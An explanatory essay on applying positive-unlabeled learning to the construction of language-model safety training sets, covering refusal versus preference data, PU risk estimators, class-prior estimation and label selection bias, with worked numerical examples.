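# Positive-unlabeled learning and the design of safety training sets

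## Why harmful-request data are only partly labeled

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning for cases where a researcher has some items known to belong to a class and a much larger set that nobody has sorted. The goal is a rule that separates the class from everything else. Medical records are the usual example. They list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but Bekker and Davis (2020) note in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a missing diagnosis does not mean the patient is healthy. The patient may never have gone to a doctor.

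Developers who train large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to refuse harmful requests have data that closely resemble positive-unlabeled data. They have a small set of prompts confirmed as harmful and a much larger set that nobody has checked for harm. Statisticians have studied such data since the early 2000s, but little published work applies their results to refusal training. It is not yet known whether those results explain when giving a model refusals to copy works better than giving it pairs of answers to compare.

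### What a safety training set contains

After a language model has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents, developers train it further on prompts with suitable answers. Most of this material has nothing to do with safety. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a full inventory for one of them, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. In the first stage of its further training, 89,642 of the 2,268,468 examples, about 4%, come from three safety collections. The rest is mathematics, code, instructions and ordinary chat, including 83,054 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. For this stage, the report describes filters for unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, repetition and off-topic requests, but none for harmful requests.

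That first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. For a prompt x with answer y, training lowers −log p(y | x), which makes the answer more probable after that prompt. A refusal example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal. For instance, a prompt that asks for the most effective poisons might be paired with "I'm not able to generate a response for that topic." This refusal is one of 20 templates in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), which samples from them at random so that the model does not fix on a single wording. Its training sets contain two harmless prompts for every harmful one.

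A preference pair has one prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the poison prompt to illustrate its dataset of 166,800 comparisons. One answer begins to give the requested help, and the other is an apology and a refusal. Which answer is marked depends on what the developer asks annotators to judge. They choose the refusal when judging harmlessness and the other answer when judging helpfulness alone.

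Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a way to train on such pairs directly, known as DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. With y₁ for the preferred answer and y₂ for the other, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log p(y₁ | x)/p_ref(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x)/p_ref(y₂ | x) ] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the likelihood of the refusal and halves that of the poison advice, then with β = 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.63. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and pairs that the model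 still ranks wrongly get more weight. SFT on the same prompt would make the refusal more likely but would not use the harmful answer.

Developers often use both methods in turn. After SFT, the Olmo 3 team ran DPO on 200,000 prompts, of which 11,881 came from the safety collections. For each prompt, they took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. The rejected answer may not be harmful, since a weak model can refuse too. Developers have to deliberately construct safe-unsafe pairs, in which exactly one answer is harmful. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes 10,000 such pairs, each made up of a refusal and a harmful answer from an existing dataset. It also describes a set of harmless prompts for which, in one version, a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal.

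### How a prompt gets a harmful label

Many labels come from red-teaming, in which testers write prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. These labels are fairly reliable because the tester knows what each prompt was for. But testers write only the prompts that occur to them, in languages they speak. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a study of safety data in 60 languages, rates human red-teaming highest for quality but notes that it is rarely done at scale in languages with little digital text.

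Automatic filters cover much more data but miss many harmful cases, so an unflagged example may still be harmful. Ji and colleagues tested several filters on prompt-answer pairs that annotators had already judged for harmfulness. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 5% of the harmful cases, Google's Perspective API 11%, Meta's Llama Guard 59% and its successor 87%. These tools date from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmark used its own definition of harm, so the percentages would not apply to current filters or to prompts without answers.

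User reports add a few more labels, but someone who asked for a dangerous recipe and received it has no reason to complain. Reports probably come mostly from users who were upset by an answer or from other people who came across it.

None of these routes marks a prompt as harmless. A prompt without a flag may be innocent, or it may be a harmful one that no tester thought of, the filter missed and the user didn't report. Checking every prompt by hand is unrealistic. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studies malicious prompts to models that take images as well as text, points to the human effort involved and the need for fresh labels whenever attack methods change.

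### The statistical problem

In PU learning, each item has features x (here the text of a prompt), a true class y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a mark s (1 if somebody labeled it). The researcher sees x and s but not y. A prompt with s = 1 is harmful, but a prompt with s = 0 may be harmful or harmless.

Three quantities describe how common positives are and how likely they are to be labeled. The class prior, π, is the share of positives in the population, Pr(y = 1). The label frequency, c, is the share of positives that are labeled, Pr(s = 1 | y = 1). The labeling propensity, e(x), is the probability that a particular positive is labeled, Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x), and c is its average over all positives. Suppose testers find and label half of all requests for malware in English but only one in fifty of the same requests in Wolof. The propensities are then 0.5 and 0.02, and c lies between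 them, depending on how many requests come in each language.

Without some further assumption, the labels do not determine how many prompts are harmful. If ten of 1,000 prompts that mention a certain chemical are labeled harmful, there may have been only ten harmful prompts, all of which reviewers found, or there may have been 500, of which reviewers found one in fifty. The data are identical in both cases. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) makes the same point in general form: a low chance of being positive and a low chance of being labeled explain an unlabeled item equally well.

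The most common approach is to assume that every positive has the same propensity, e(x) = c, which is called "selected completely at random", or SCAR. Under SCAR, the labeled positives are a representative sample of all positives, and the assumption is popular because ordinary classification methods then work after small corrections. Bekker and Davis consider it a very strong assumption, and in their experiments classifiers got worse when the method assumed SCAR and it was false. SCAR is clearly doubtful for red-team prompts, because testers don't choose their subjects at random.

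PU learning also assumes that every label is correct, which is only approximately true here. Neuwinger and colleagues generated their harmful prompts automatically, and safety experts who reviewed a sample endorsed 91% of the harmful labels.

### One pool or two collections

In an invented example, a developer has 3,000 prompts that testers wrote and reviewers confirmed as harmful, 3,000 prompts that reviewers confirmed as harmless, and 1,000,000 unchecked prompts from user logs. Of the unchecked prompts, 1%, or 10,000, are harmful, but the developer does not know this percentage or which of these prompts are harmful. Calculations on this example use published formulas and error rates, but the results are not findings from any study.

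The 3,000 harmful prompts and the million log entries come from different places. Statisticians call this the two-sample setting, in which one sample is drawn from the positives and another from the whole population, positives included. The class prior π in the example is therefore 0.01, the share of harmful prompts in the logs. The label frequency c is less natural here because the labeled prompts were never part of the logs. If the two collections are merged, as Bekker and Davis do in their survey, 3,000 of the 13,000 harmful prompts are labeled, so c is about 0.23.

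In the one-sample setting there is a single pool, and reviewers label some of the positives inside it. Suppose the developer had started with the million log entries alone and reviewers had found 3,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. Then c is 0.30. The labeled share of the pool is about cπ, or 0.3%, a relation that Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, state for this setting. Taking the labeled prompts out leaves 7,000 harmful ones among 997,000, which is 0.70% and no longer 1%. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the general formula for what remains:

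(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

Because of this difference, a method that assumes 1% of the remaining pool is harmful would allow for 9,970 harmful prompts when there are 7,000, over 40% too many. Wang and colleagues found that algorithms designed for two samples lose considerable accuracy on one-sample data unless they are adapted, and that most earlier comparisons had used one-sample data without adapting them. Safety teams can easily end up with a mixture of the two settings when they combine red-team prompts from outside the logs with filter flags from inside them.

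Fang and colleagues also treat user prompts as an unlabeled mixture of malicious and benign, which makes their work the closest published link between the two fields. They tested mixtures with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% malicious prompts, or between 1,000 and 100,000 in a pool of a million. They chose these ratios to imitate the rarity of attacks in real use but did not measure the actual rate, so the ratios don't establish whether 1% is realistic.

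Even if only 1% of the pool is harmful, the hidden harmful prompts outnumber the labeled ones by more than three to one. If the developer uses the whole pool as general data and the answers comply, the training set will contain 10,000 examples of answering harmful requests and 3,000 of refusing them. A filter only partly solves this. Ji and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard caught 59% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag 5,900 harmful prompts in the pool and about 55,000 harmless ones, and miss 4,100 harmful prompts. Because about nine in ten flags would be wrong, a person needs to check each flag before it counts as a label.

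The 3,000 verified harmless prompts fall outside PU learning proper, which assumes no verified negatives. Wang and colleagues give the usual reason, that in many applications negatives are harder to collect than positives. In safety work, negatives can be easier to collect. If 1% of log entries are harmful, reviewers reading at random would find 3,000 harmless entries after about 3,030, but would have to read about 300,000 to find 3,000 harmful ones. A random batch lacks borderline harmless prompts, which resemble a harmful request in wording or subject and are hard to verify. Neuwinger and colleagues made such prompts by replacing the dangerous words in harmful requests with innocent ones. Their experts endorsed only 65% of the harmless labels, often because the softened version still read as harmful.

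### Where the analogy is loose

Unlike a PU classifier, which returns a label, a language model returns an answer, and that answer may not match how the model internally classifies the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along different internal directions. Shifting a model's internal state along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it represented the request as harmful. A model can therefore learn to refuse more without learning anything about harm, a possibility that no PU theorem covers.

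Many good answers also fall between full help and refusal, which a yes-or-no label cannot record. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) shows hand-picked cases in which a model accepts the legitimate part of a request, declines the risky part and offers a safe alternative. Neuwinger and colleagues use a separate category for prompts that deserve a useful answer without the dangerous details. These make up about a tenth of the harmless prompts in their training collection.

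Whether a request is harmful can also depend on context that the text leaves out. A nurse and someone who plans to hurt a relative may ask about medication doses in identical words. Neuwinger and colleagues dropped two categories from one of their sources, copyright and requests that come with background material, because the prompt alone was not enough to determine whether those requests were harmful. PU theory can partly handle this ambiguity, since it allows a given text to have, say, a 0.3 probability of being harmful across everyone who might send it. But some PU methods assume that the features separate the two classes perfectly, and these methods become less reliable when the text doesn't reveal intent.

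The medical comparison is weakest on policy, because a clinic's rules don't affect whether a patient has diabetes, but a developer's rules partly determine whether a prompt counts as harmful. Fang and colleagues define malicious prompts as those meant to cause unsafe behavior, including requests for "policy-violating" output. If a company relaxes its rules on drug questions, some labeled positives stop being positive and π falls, even though users' requests haven't changed. Existing datasets also use different criteria. CoCoNot, one of the three safety collections in Olmo 3, contains requests that a model should not simply carry out. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), only 2,596 of CoCoNot's 6,526 prompts raise safety concerns. The others include incomplete questions, requests that the model has no means to fulfil, and prompts that treat it as a person.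 A developer who labels the whole collection "harmful" therefore unintentionally broadens the positive class.

PU learning therefore fits the task of sorting prompts under a fixed policy well. It also offers an analogy for the next step, in which training changes what the model writes, but experiments have to confirm that the analogy holds.

### What a builder has to settle

The developer in the example has to make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The developer first needs to know whether a classifier can learn to recognize harm from 3,000 harmful prompts and a million unchecked ones, and how much the 3,000 harmless prompts would add. The developer also needs a way to find out whether the million contains 1% harmful requests or 5%, and, if testers and filters find some kinds of harm far more often than others, a way to correct for the kinds they miss. The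 next decision is which of the million prompts to remove before the rest becomes general data. The developer can then choose the form of the safety data, which requires knowing what a model can learn about harm from a refusal example but not from a preference pair, and whether experiments that compare the two support this difference. Finally, the developer has to choose the proportions of harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts, and test both the dataset and the trained model with incomplete labels.

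## Training a harm classifier without verified harmless prompts

The easiest way to train a classifier on the developer's data is to treat every prompt in the log pool as harmless, but this would teach the classifier to miss harmful requests. The pool contains 10,000 harmful prompts, and training would penalize the classifier each time it flagged one. PU learning also starts by treating the pool as harmless, but then corrects for the harmful prompts in it. The correction doesn't require identifying those prompts, because the labeled prompts show how the classifier scores harmful requests and π gives the share of the pool that is harmful.

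### The unbiased risk

A classifier gives each prompt a score, and a loss function turns the score into a penalty. Let loss(harmful) be the penalty if the prompt is in fact harmful, and loss(harmless) the penalty if it is harmless. E₊, E₋ and E_u stand for averages over harmful prompts, harmless prompts and the unchecked pool. The risk of a classifier is its average penalty over all prompts:

R = π·E₊[loss(harmful)] + (1 − π)·E₋[loss(harmless)].

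The labeled prompts are enough to estimate the first term. The second seems to require verified harmless prompts. However, the pool is a mixture of both classes, so if every prompt in it counts as harmless, its average penalty is

E_u[loss(harmless)] = π·E₊[loss(harmless)] + (1 − π)·E₋[loss(harmless)].

The last term here is the missing one. Solving for it and substituting gives the PU risk, which Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama published in this general form in 2015:

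R = π·E₊[loss(harmful)] + E_u[loss(harmless)] − π·E₊[loss(harmless)].

The first term penalizes the classifier for missing harmful prompts. The second penalizes it for every prompt it flags in the pool, whether or not the flag is correct. The third subtracts the penalty for correct flags, using the labeled prompts to estimate how many there are.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, and each mistake counts as 1. The first term is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The classifier flags 2.78% of the pool, so the second term is 0.0278. The subtracted term is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The total is 0.0218, exactly the error rate that full labels would give (0.002 from missed harm and 0.0198 from false flags). With a finite sample the estimate varies, but it is unbiased, meaning right on average, only if π is correct and the labeled prompts are representative, as SCAR assumes.

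For some loss functions the two penalties always add up to 1, and the formula becomes simpler:

R = 2π·E₊[loss(harmful)] + E_u[loss(harmless)] − π.

The developer can then train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the labeled prompts from the pool, provided the labeled prompts have a total weight of 2π, or 0.02, and the pool has a total weight of 1.

Some methods work differently. Fang and colleagues' detector, for example, uses the model's internal representations to estimate how malicious each unlabeled prompt is, then trains a classifier on those estimates. The risk formula needs a model that outputs a class score, which a generative model does not do by itself. *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025) addresses this for image generators by building a binary classification objective into their training, then applying the PU correction to it.

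### Why flexible models push the estimate below zero

The third term is subtracted, so training can lower the estimated risk by making the classifier very confident that the labeled prompts are harmful, which makes that term large. In a simple model, this also raises the scores of similar prompts in the pool, which increases the second term. A large neural network can avoid that increase by memorizing the 3,000 labeled prompts and giving everything in the pool a low score. The first two terms are then zero, the third is 0.01, and the estimated risk is −0.01. On new prompts, this classifier would miss almost all the harmful ones, and its true error rate would be about 0.01. With the logistic loss, which has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely.

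The second and third terms together estimate (1 − π)·E₋[loss(harmless)], an average of penalties, which cannot be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore put a floor under that part:

R = π·E₊[loss(harmful)] + max{0, E_u[loss(harmless)] − π·E₊[loss(harmless)]}.

Their algorithm computes the harmless part separately for each small batch of training data. If it is negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorizing. Otherwise, training proceeds as usual. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. If a classifier is fixed in advance and wrongly flags at least 1% of harmless prompts, their bound puts the probability of a negative harmless part below 10⁻⁸⁰ for the developer's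 sample sizes. A negative value during training is therefore good evidence of overfitting, unless π is wrong or the labeled prompts are unrepresentative.

Kiryo and colleagues compared the two estimators on four tasks, each with 1,000 labeled positives. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four, while the non-negative one did not. The non-negative estimator also beat supervised learning on three tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth, which was sorting newsgroup posts by topic. But positives made up 40% to 50% of the data, and the supervised classifiers had only about 250 to 560 negatives to learn from. The researchers chose that number using a formula, so that PU learning could be expected to do better than supervised learning if it had enough unlabeled data.

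Results are weaker when positives are rare. In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) used 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of items were positive, and hid some of the positive labels at random. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random positive above a random negative, so guessing would score 0.50. With a five-layer neural network, both the unbiased and the non-negative estimators scored between 0.53 and 0.56. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.81 to 0.86 with the non-negative estimator, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 when it treated unlabeled items as negative and 0.90 when it had every label. The correction clearly helped, but only with a suitable learner. The datasets were small tables of 540 to 5,000 rows, some with only a few dozen positives, so a developer with 3,000 labeled prompts and a pretrained language model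 might do considerably better.

### Comparison with ordinary supervised learning

The developer could also ignore the pool and train on the 3,000 harmful and 3,000 verified harmless prompts. Niu and colleagues compared the two approaches through their estimation error, the amount by which a trained classifier's risk exceeds that of the best classifier of the same type. With n₊ labeled positives, n₋ verified negatives and n_u unlabeled items, they proved that with high probability this error is at most

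K·[π/√n₊ + (1 − π)/√n₋] for supervised learning, and

K·[2π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u] for PU learning.

K is the same in both bounds. It depends on the loss function, the flexibility of the classifier and the required level of confidence. The PU bound has 2π because it uses the labeled positives twice, once for missed harm and once for the refund. Subtracting π/√n₊ from both sides shows that the PU bound is tighter when

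π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n₋.

In the running example, the left side is 0.01/√3,000 + 1/√1,000,000, or about 0.0012. The right side is 0.99/√3,000, or about 0.0181. The ratio is about 0.07, which strongly favors PU learning. The developer would need about 700,000 verified harmless prompts before the supervised bound became tighter.

The advantage is so large because 99% of the pool is harmless. An unchecked prompt is therefore almost as informative as a verified harmless one, and the developer has a million of them. The correction for the other 1% adds little error. By this measure, about 3,100 unchecked prompts would match the 3,000 verified ones. If half the pool were harmful, the correction would be much larger, and supervised learning would have a slightly tighter bound than positive-unlabeled learning with a million unchecked prompts.

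Niu and colleagues also tested the condition experimentally. With 45 positives, 5 negatives and equally common classes, the condition predicts that PU learning overtakes supervised learning at 45 unlabeled items, and the measured error rates crossed close to that point. Results on nine benchmark datasets also agreed well with the theory. These experiments used at most 300 unlabeled items and fairly simple classifiers, so they provide little evidence about large neural networks.

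A developer who has all three kinds of data can combine the two approaches, which the condition treats as alternatives. The 3,000 harmless prompts would add little to the estimate of average error. If the losses vary about equally in each group, the most precise combination would give those prompts about 0.3% of the weight in estimating the part of the error that comes from harmless prompts. The 3,000 prompts are probably more useful for measuring how often the finished classifier flags harmless requests.

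### How much the bound can support

A tighter upper bound does not prove a smaller error. Niu and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful because they derived both bounds with the same technique, and their experiments support this. But the bounds are loose. At 95% confidence, K is at least 3, even before it accounts for the classifier's flexibility. With K = 3, the supervised guarantee allows an excess error of 0.054, although a classifier that labels everything harmless has an error rate of only 0.01. The PU guarantee beats that trivial classifier only if K is below about 7.3, and K is probably much larger for a network that processes text. The ratio of 0.07 is therefore a reason to try PU learning, but it does not guarantee that the resulting classifier will be useful.

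The bound also assumes that the labeled prompts are representative. Zavitsanos and Paliouras give a formula for the error in the estimated risk when they are not. In the notation used here it is

π·Cov₊( e(x)/c, loss(harmful) − loss(harmless) ),

where Cov₊ is the covariance across harmful prompts. The error is zero under SCAR, because e(x) is then constant. It is negative if testers tend to label the prompts that the classifier finds easy.

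Suppose half of all harmful requests are blatant and half are veiled, but 90% of the labeled ones are blatant. A classifier that catches 95% of the blatant requests and 20% of the veiled ones would appear to miss 12.5% of harmful requests, when it misses 42.5%. The estimated risk would be too low by 0.006, and collecting more prompts from the same testers would not reduce this error. Reweighting the labeled prompts can reduce it, but only with some knowledge of the labeling propensities.

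Evidence from AI safety data suggests that the problem is serious. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that raise alarms about the actions of AI agents. They wanted to find false alarms, so their positive class was safe behavior. Their labeled positives were 40 verified-safe records per setting that the monitor had let through, but they were looking for safe records that it had flagged, so the labeled examples were necessarily unrepresentative. Reviewers who checked the 27 alarms ranked highest by the non-negative estimator would have found 12.67 false ones on average, compared with 12 using the monitor's own scores and about as many using a random choice of 27. With a method that Yan and colleagues designed for this mismatch, they would have found 22.67. The small number of labeled records may also have contributed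 to the estimator's failure, but the gain from the new method suggests that selection was a large part of it.

### Giving missed harm more weight

Even a perfect estimate of average error would be a poor guide for the developer. The classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts has an error rate of 2.18%, while one that labels every prompt harmless has an error rate of 1%. Minimizing average error would favor the second, even though it catches no harmful prompts.

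The usual remedy is to multiply the penalty for missed harm by a weight w:

w·π·E₊[loss(harmful)] + E_u[loss(harmless)] − π·E₊[loss(harmless)].

The weight w applies only to the first term. The third term also uses harmful prompts, but it corrects the harmless part, so its coefficient has to stay at π. The useful classifier now scores 0.002w + 0.0198 and the trivial one scores 0.01w, so the useful one has the lower score once w exceeds about 2.5. At w = 99, which gives the two classes equal total weight, the scores are 0.22 and 0.99.

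The weight also changes which prompts the classifier should flag. The ideal classifier flags any prompt whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + w). That threshold is 50% without extra weight (w = 1) and 1% at w = 99, low enough that the classifier will flag many borderline harmless prompts. The choice of w therefore depends on how many false flags the developer will accept to avoid one missed harmful request.

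Niu and colleagues did not analyze weighted errors, but the same steps work with a weight. The extra penalty adds the same amount to both bounds, so their condition does not change, although PU learning's advantage shrinks. Without weighting, the supervised bound is about 13 times the PU bound. At w = 99, the bounds are 0.036K and 0.019K, a ratio of less than two. Most of the remaining PU bound comes from having only 3,000 labeled harmful prompts. An unlimited supply of logs would lower it only to 0.018K, while another 3,000 representative harmful prompts would lower it to 0.014K. A developer who cares mainly about missed harm should therefore spend the labeling budget on finding more harmful prompts.

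Zavitsanos and Paliouras reweight individual items instead. They note that when positives are rare, the first term of the PU risk is close to zero and the unlabeled data dominate training. They use the focal loss, which multiplies an item's logarithmic penalty by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the class the item counts as. An item at p = 0.9 keeps a thousandth of its penalty and one at p = 0.3 keeps about a third, so training concentrates on the difficult cases. They measured precision averaged over all levels of recall, on which guessing would score about 0.06 for their datasets. With a quarter of the positives labeled, the focal loss raised XGBoost's score from 0.43 to 0.52, compared with 0.65 with full labels. An existing random-forest method for PU data did equally well.

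### When the class prior is unknown

All these formulas use π, which the developer does not know. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) examines how much data a learner needs without it. If some available classifier makes no errors, the learner can do without π. It considers only the classifiers that flag every labeled positive and picks the one that flags the fewest items in the pool. To get the error below ε, it needs roughly d/ε labeled positives and d/ε unlabeled items, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. The learner may need about ten times as many labeled prompts if labeling is biased so that some kind of harmful request appears among the labels at a tenth of its natural share, and the guarantee no longer holds if that kind never appears.

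Harm detection doesn't meet this condition, because a nurse and a poisoner can send the same words, so every available classifier makes some errors. In this case, a learner that knows π needs roughly d/ε² items of each kind to come within ε of the best classifier's error rate, and halving ε quadruples the data required. These are worst-case rates with unspecified constants, so the developer can't use them to determine whether 3,000 prompts are enough.

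Without π, no amount of data is enough in general. Mansouri and Ben-David prove this with a small example. Suppose all users send the same text, and it is harmful either 1% or 99% of the time. The labeled set and the pool contain only that text in both cases, so the data look identical. Whichever label the learner chooses, it is wrong 99% of the time in one of the two cases, while the best classifier for that case is wrong only 1% of the time. More generally, when π is under one half, a learner without π cannot guarantee an error below (1 − π)/π times the best achievable error, a factor of 99 when π is 1%.

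A rough value of π helps a great deal. Mansouri and Ben-David analyze a learner that uses a guess for π in the simplified PU risk. If the developer assumes 5% and the truth is 1%, the guaranteed error is up to nine times the best achievable one, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If the developer assumes 1% and the truth is 5%, there is no guarantee. Kiryo and colleagues saw a milder version of this asymmetry when they gave their algorithm priors between 80% and 120% of the true value. Low guesses generally hurt the results more than high ones, and slightly high guesses sometimes improved them. They attribute this to overfitting, since a higher assumed prior makes the floor take effect more often. Both findings favor guessing high until the developer has a proper estimate of π.

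### When labeled prompts come out of the pool

In the one-sample version of the example, removing the labeled prompts lowers the pool's harmful share from 1% to 0.70%, but the third term of the PU risk still subtracts the penalty for flagging harmful prompts as if they made up 1% of the pool.

The classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag 25,400 of the remaining 997,000 prompts, or a fraction of 0.0255. Subtracting the correction of 0.008 gives an estimate of 0.0175 for the harmless part, instead of the true 0.0198. The error is worse for a more precise classifier. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, the estimate would be −0.0014. The non-negative algorithm would treat this negative estimate as a sign of overfitting and train the classifier to flag fewer prompts.

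Wang and colleagues derived a corrected risk for this setting. With E_r for the average over the remaining pool, it is

π·E₊[loss(harmful) − (1 − c)·loss(harmless)] + (1 − cπ)·E_r[loss(harmless)].

The subtracted term now covers only the share 1 − c of harmful prompts that is still unlabeled. They also show that the developer can get the same effect more simply by putting the labeled prompts back into the pool when computing the unlabeled term, while still using them as labeled positives in the other two terms. In the example, this restores the flagged share to 2.78% and the harmless part to 0.0198.

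Wang and colleagues tested the correction on image datasets with roughly equal classes. On the harder of two tasks built from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it raised the accuracy of the unbiased estimator from 66.2% to 77.2% and that of the non-negative one from 74.3% to 77.7%. Without it, accuracy fell as the number of labeled positives grew, because each additional label distorted the pool further. With the correction, however, one of the other algorithms lost about a point of accuracy on the same task, and the non-negative estimator sometimes became slightly worse at ranking positives above negatives. No algorithm in the benchmark was best in every case, and some of the older, simpler ones did well.

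If a developer has both kinds of labels, the log entries that reviewers confirmed as harmful should stay in the pool for the unlabeled term, but the red-team prompts should be left out because they were never part of the logs. Adding all 3,000 red-team prompts would raise the pool's harmful share from 1% to about 1.3% and bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

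## Estimating how common harmful requests are

The number of labeled prompts mostly reflects how long testers worked, so the developer can't infer π from it. Several methods estimate π by comparing the labeled prompts with the pool, but all of them assume something about how much the two classes overlap. A developer who can read some of the logs can estimate π more simply, without this assumption.

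### Two mixtures that produce the same data

Suppose that the labeled prompts are representative and that prompts come in three kinds. Explicit requests ask outright for something the policy forbids. Ambiguous ones, such as questions about lethal doses, come from nurses as well as poisoners. Ordinary ones have nothing to do with harm. The developer can see that 40% of the labeled prompts are explicit and 60% ambiguous, and can count each kind in the pool. At least two explanations fit these numbers:

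| Kind of prompt | In the pool | Harmful if π = 1% | Harmful if π = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Ambiguous | 26,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | 970,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Under both explanations, the harmful prompts split 40 to 60, as the labeled ones do, so more data of the same type would not show which one is correct. The second explanation only requires that half of the explicit requests are harmless, perhaps because novelists or safety researchers wrote them.

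Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, write this out in general form. With P₊ and P₋ for the distributions of harmful and harmless prompts, the pool is

π·P₊ + (1 − π)·P₋ = (π − γ)·P₊ + (1 − π + γ)·P₋′,

where γ is any amount up to π and P₋′ is a new "harmless" class made of the old one plus the harmful prompts that were moved into it. Every value of π below the true one therefore fits the data. Values that are too high can be ruled out, however. If π were 2%, the pool would have to contain 8,000 explicit requests, and it has 4,000. The data thus set an upper limit on π. To find it, the developer divides each kind's share of the pool by its share of the labeled prompts and takes the smallest result, here 0.4% ÷ 40% = 1%.

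The upper limit equals π only under a further assumption. Bekker and Davis list four, from strongest to weakest:

- The two classes do not overlap at all.
- Some region that particular feature values define, known as an anchor set, contains only positives.
- Some region of this type exists, but any function may define it.
- The negative class is not itself a mixture that contains the positive class. This condition is called irreducibility.

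The 0.5% explanation violates even the weakest assumption, irreducibility, because its harmless class contains 2,000 explicit and 3,000 ambiguous prompts that together look exactly like the harmful class. But irreducibility alone is of limited practical use because, as Garg and colleagues note, an estimator that relies on it can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. Their own method relies on finding a region that contains only positives.

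Whether harmful requests have such a region depends partly on the policy. Every prompt containing a certain text is positive by definition if the policy forbids answering that text no matter who sends it. But if the policy depends on the sender's intent, even an explicit request may be innocent, and there may be no pure region.

### The Elkan-Noto estimator

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published the best-known estimator in 2008. It first trains a classifier to predict whether a prompt is labeled, not whether it is harmful. Under SCAR,

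Pr(s = 1 | x) = c · Pr(y = 1 | x),

so for a prompt that is certainly harmful, the ideal classifier's output is c. The developer therefore holds out some labeled prompts, averages the classifier's output on them to get c, and divides the labeled share of the data by c.

In the one-sample version of the example, reviewers have labeled 3,000 of the million log entries, or 0.3%. The developer trains a classifier on four fifths of the data and finds that its average output on the 600 held-out labeled prompts is 0.30. The estimate of π is then 0.003 ÷ 0.30 = 1%.

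The last step changes if the labeled prompts come from testers instead of the logs. For this case, Bekker and Davis give a conversion that amounts to multiplying (1 − c)/c by the ratio of labeled to unlabeled prompts. With c at 0.231, the estimated share of harmful prompts in the logs is 3.33 × 0.003 = 1%. Dividing the labeled share by c would give 1.3%, the share of harmful prompts in the merged collection.

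The average equals c only if the classes do not overlap. Under the table's first explanation, reviewers would have labeled 1,200 of the 4,000 explicit prompts and 1,800 of the 26,000 ambiguous ones, so an ideal classifier would output 0.30 for explicit prompts and 0.07 for ambiguous ones. The average over labeled prompts is 0.16, and the estimate of π is 1.9%, almost twice the true value. In general, the estimate equals the true π divided by the average probability of harm among harmful prompts, which is 0.54 here. Any overlap makes this average probability less than 1 and raises the estimate.

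Large neural networks add another source of error because they can memorize the hidden positives in the pool as unlabeled. Garg and colleagues found that estimates from most methods got worse as training went on. On a set of photographs where half of the pool was positive, the Elkan-Noto estimate was off by 19 percentage points, even though they stopped training at the best point, which they chose using true labels that a developer would not have.

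### Mixture proportion estimation

Researchers call the general problem mixture proportion estimation. One approach finds the factor θ that scales the distribution of labeled prompts to match the pool as closely as possible, and uses θ as the estimate of π. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that this overestimates π when the classes overlap. In the example, the θ that minimizes the squared differences is 3.3%, because the method uses harmful requests alone to account for 26,000 ambiguous prompts. This value is impossible because it implies about 13,000 explicit requests in a pool that contains 4,000.

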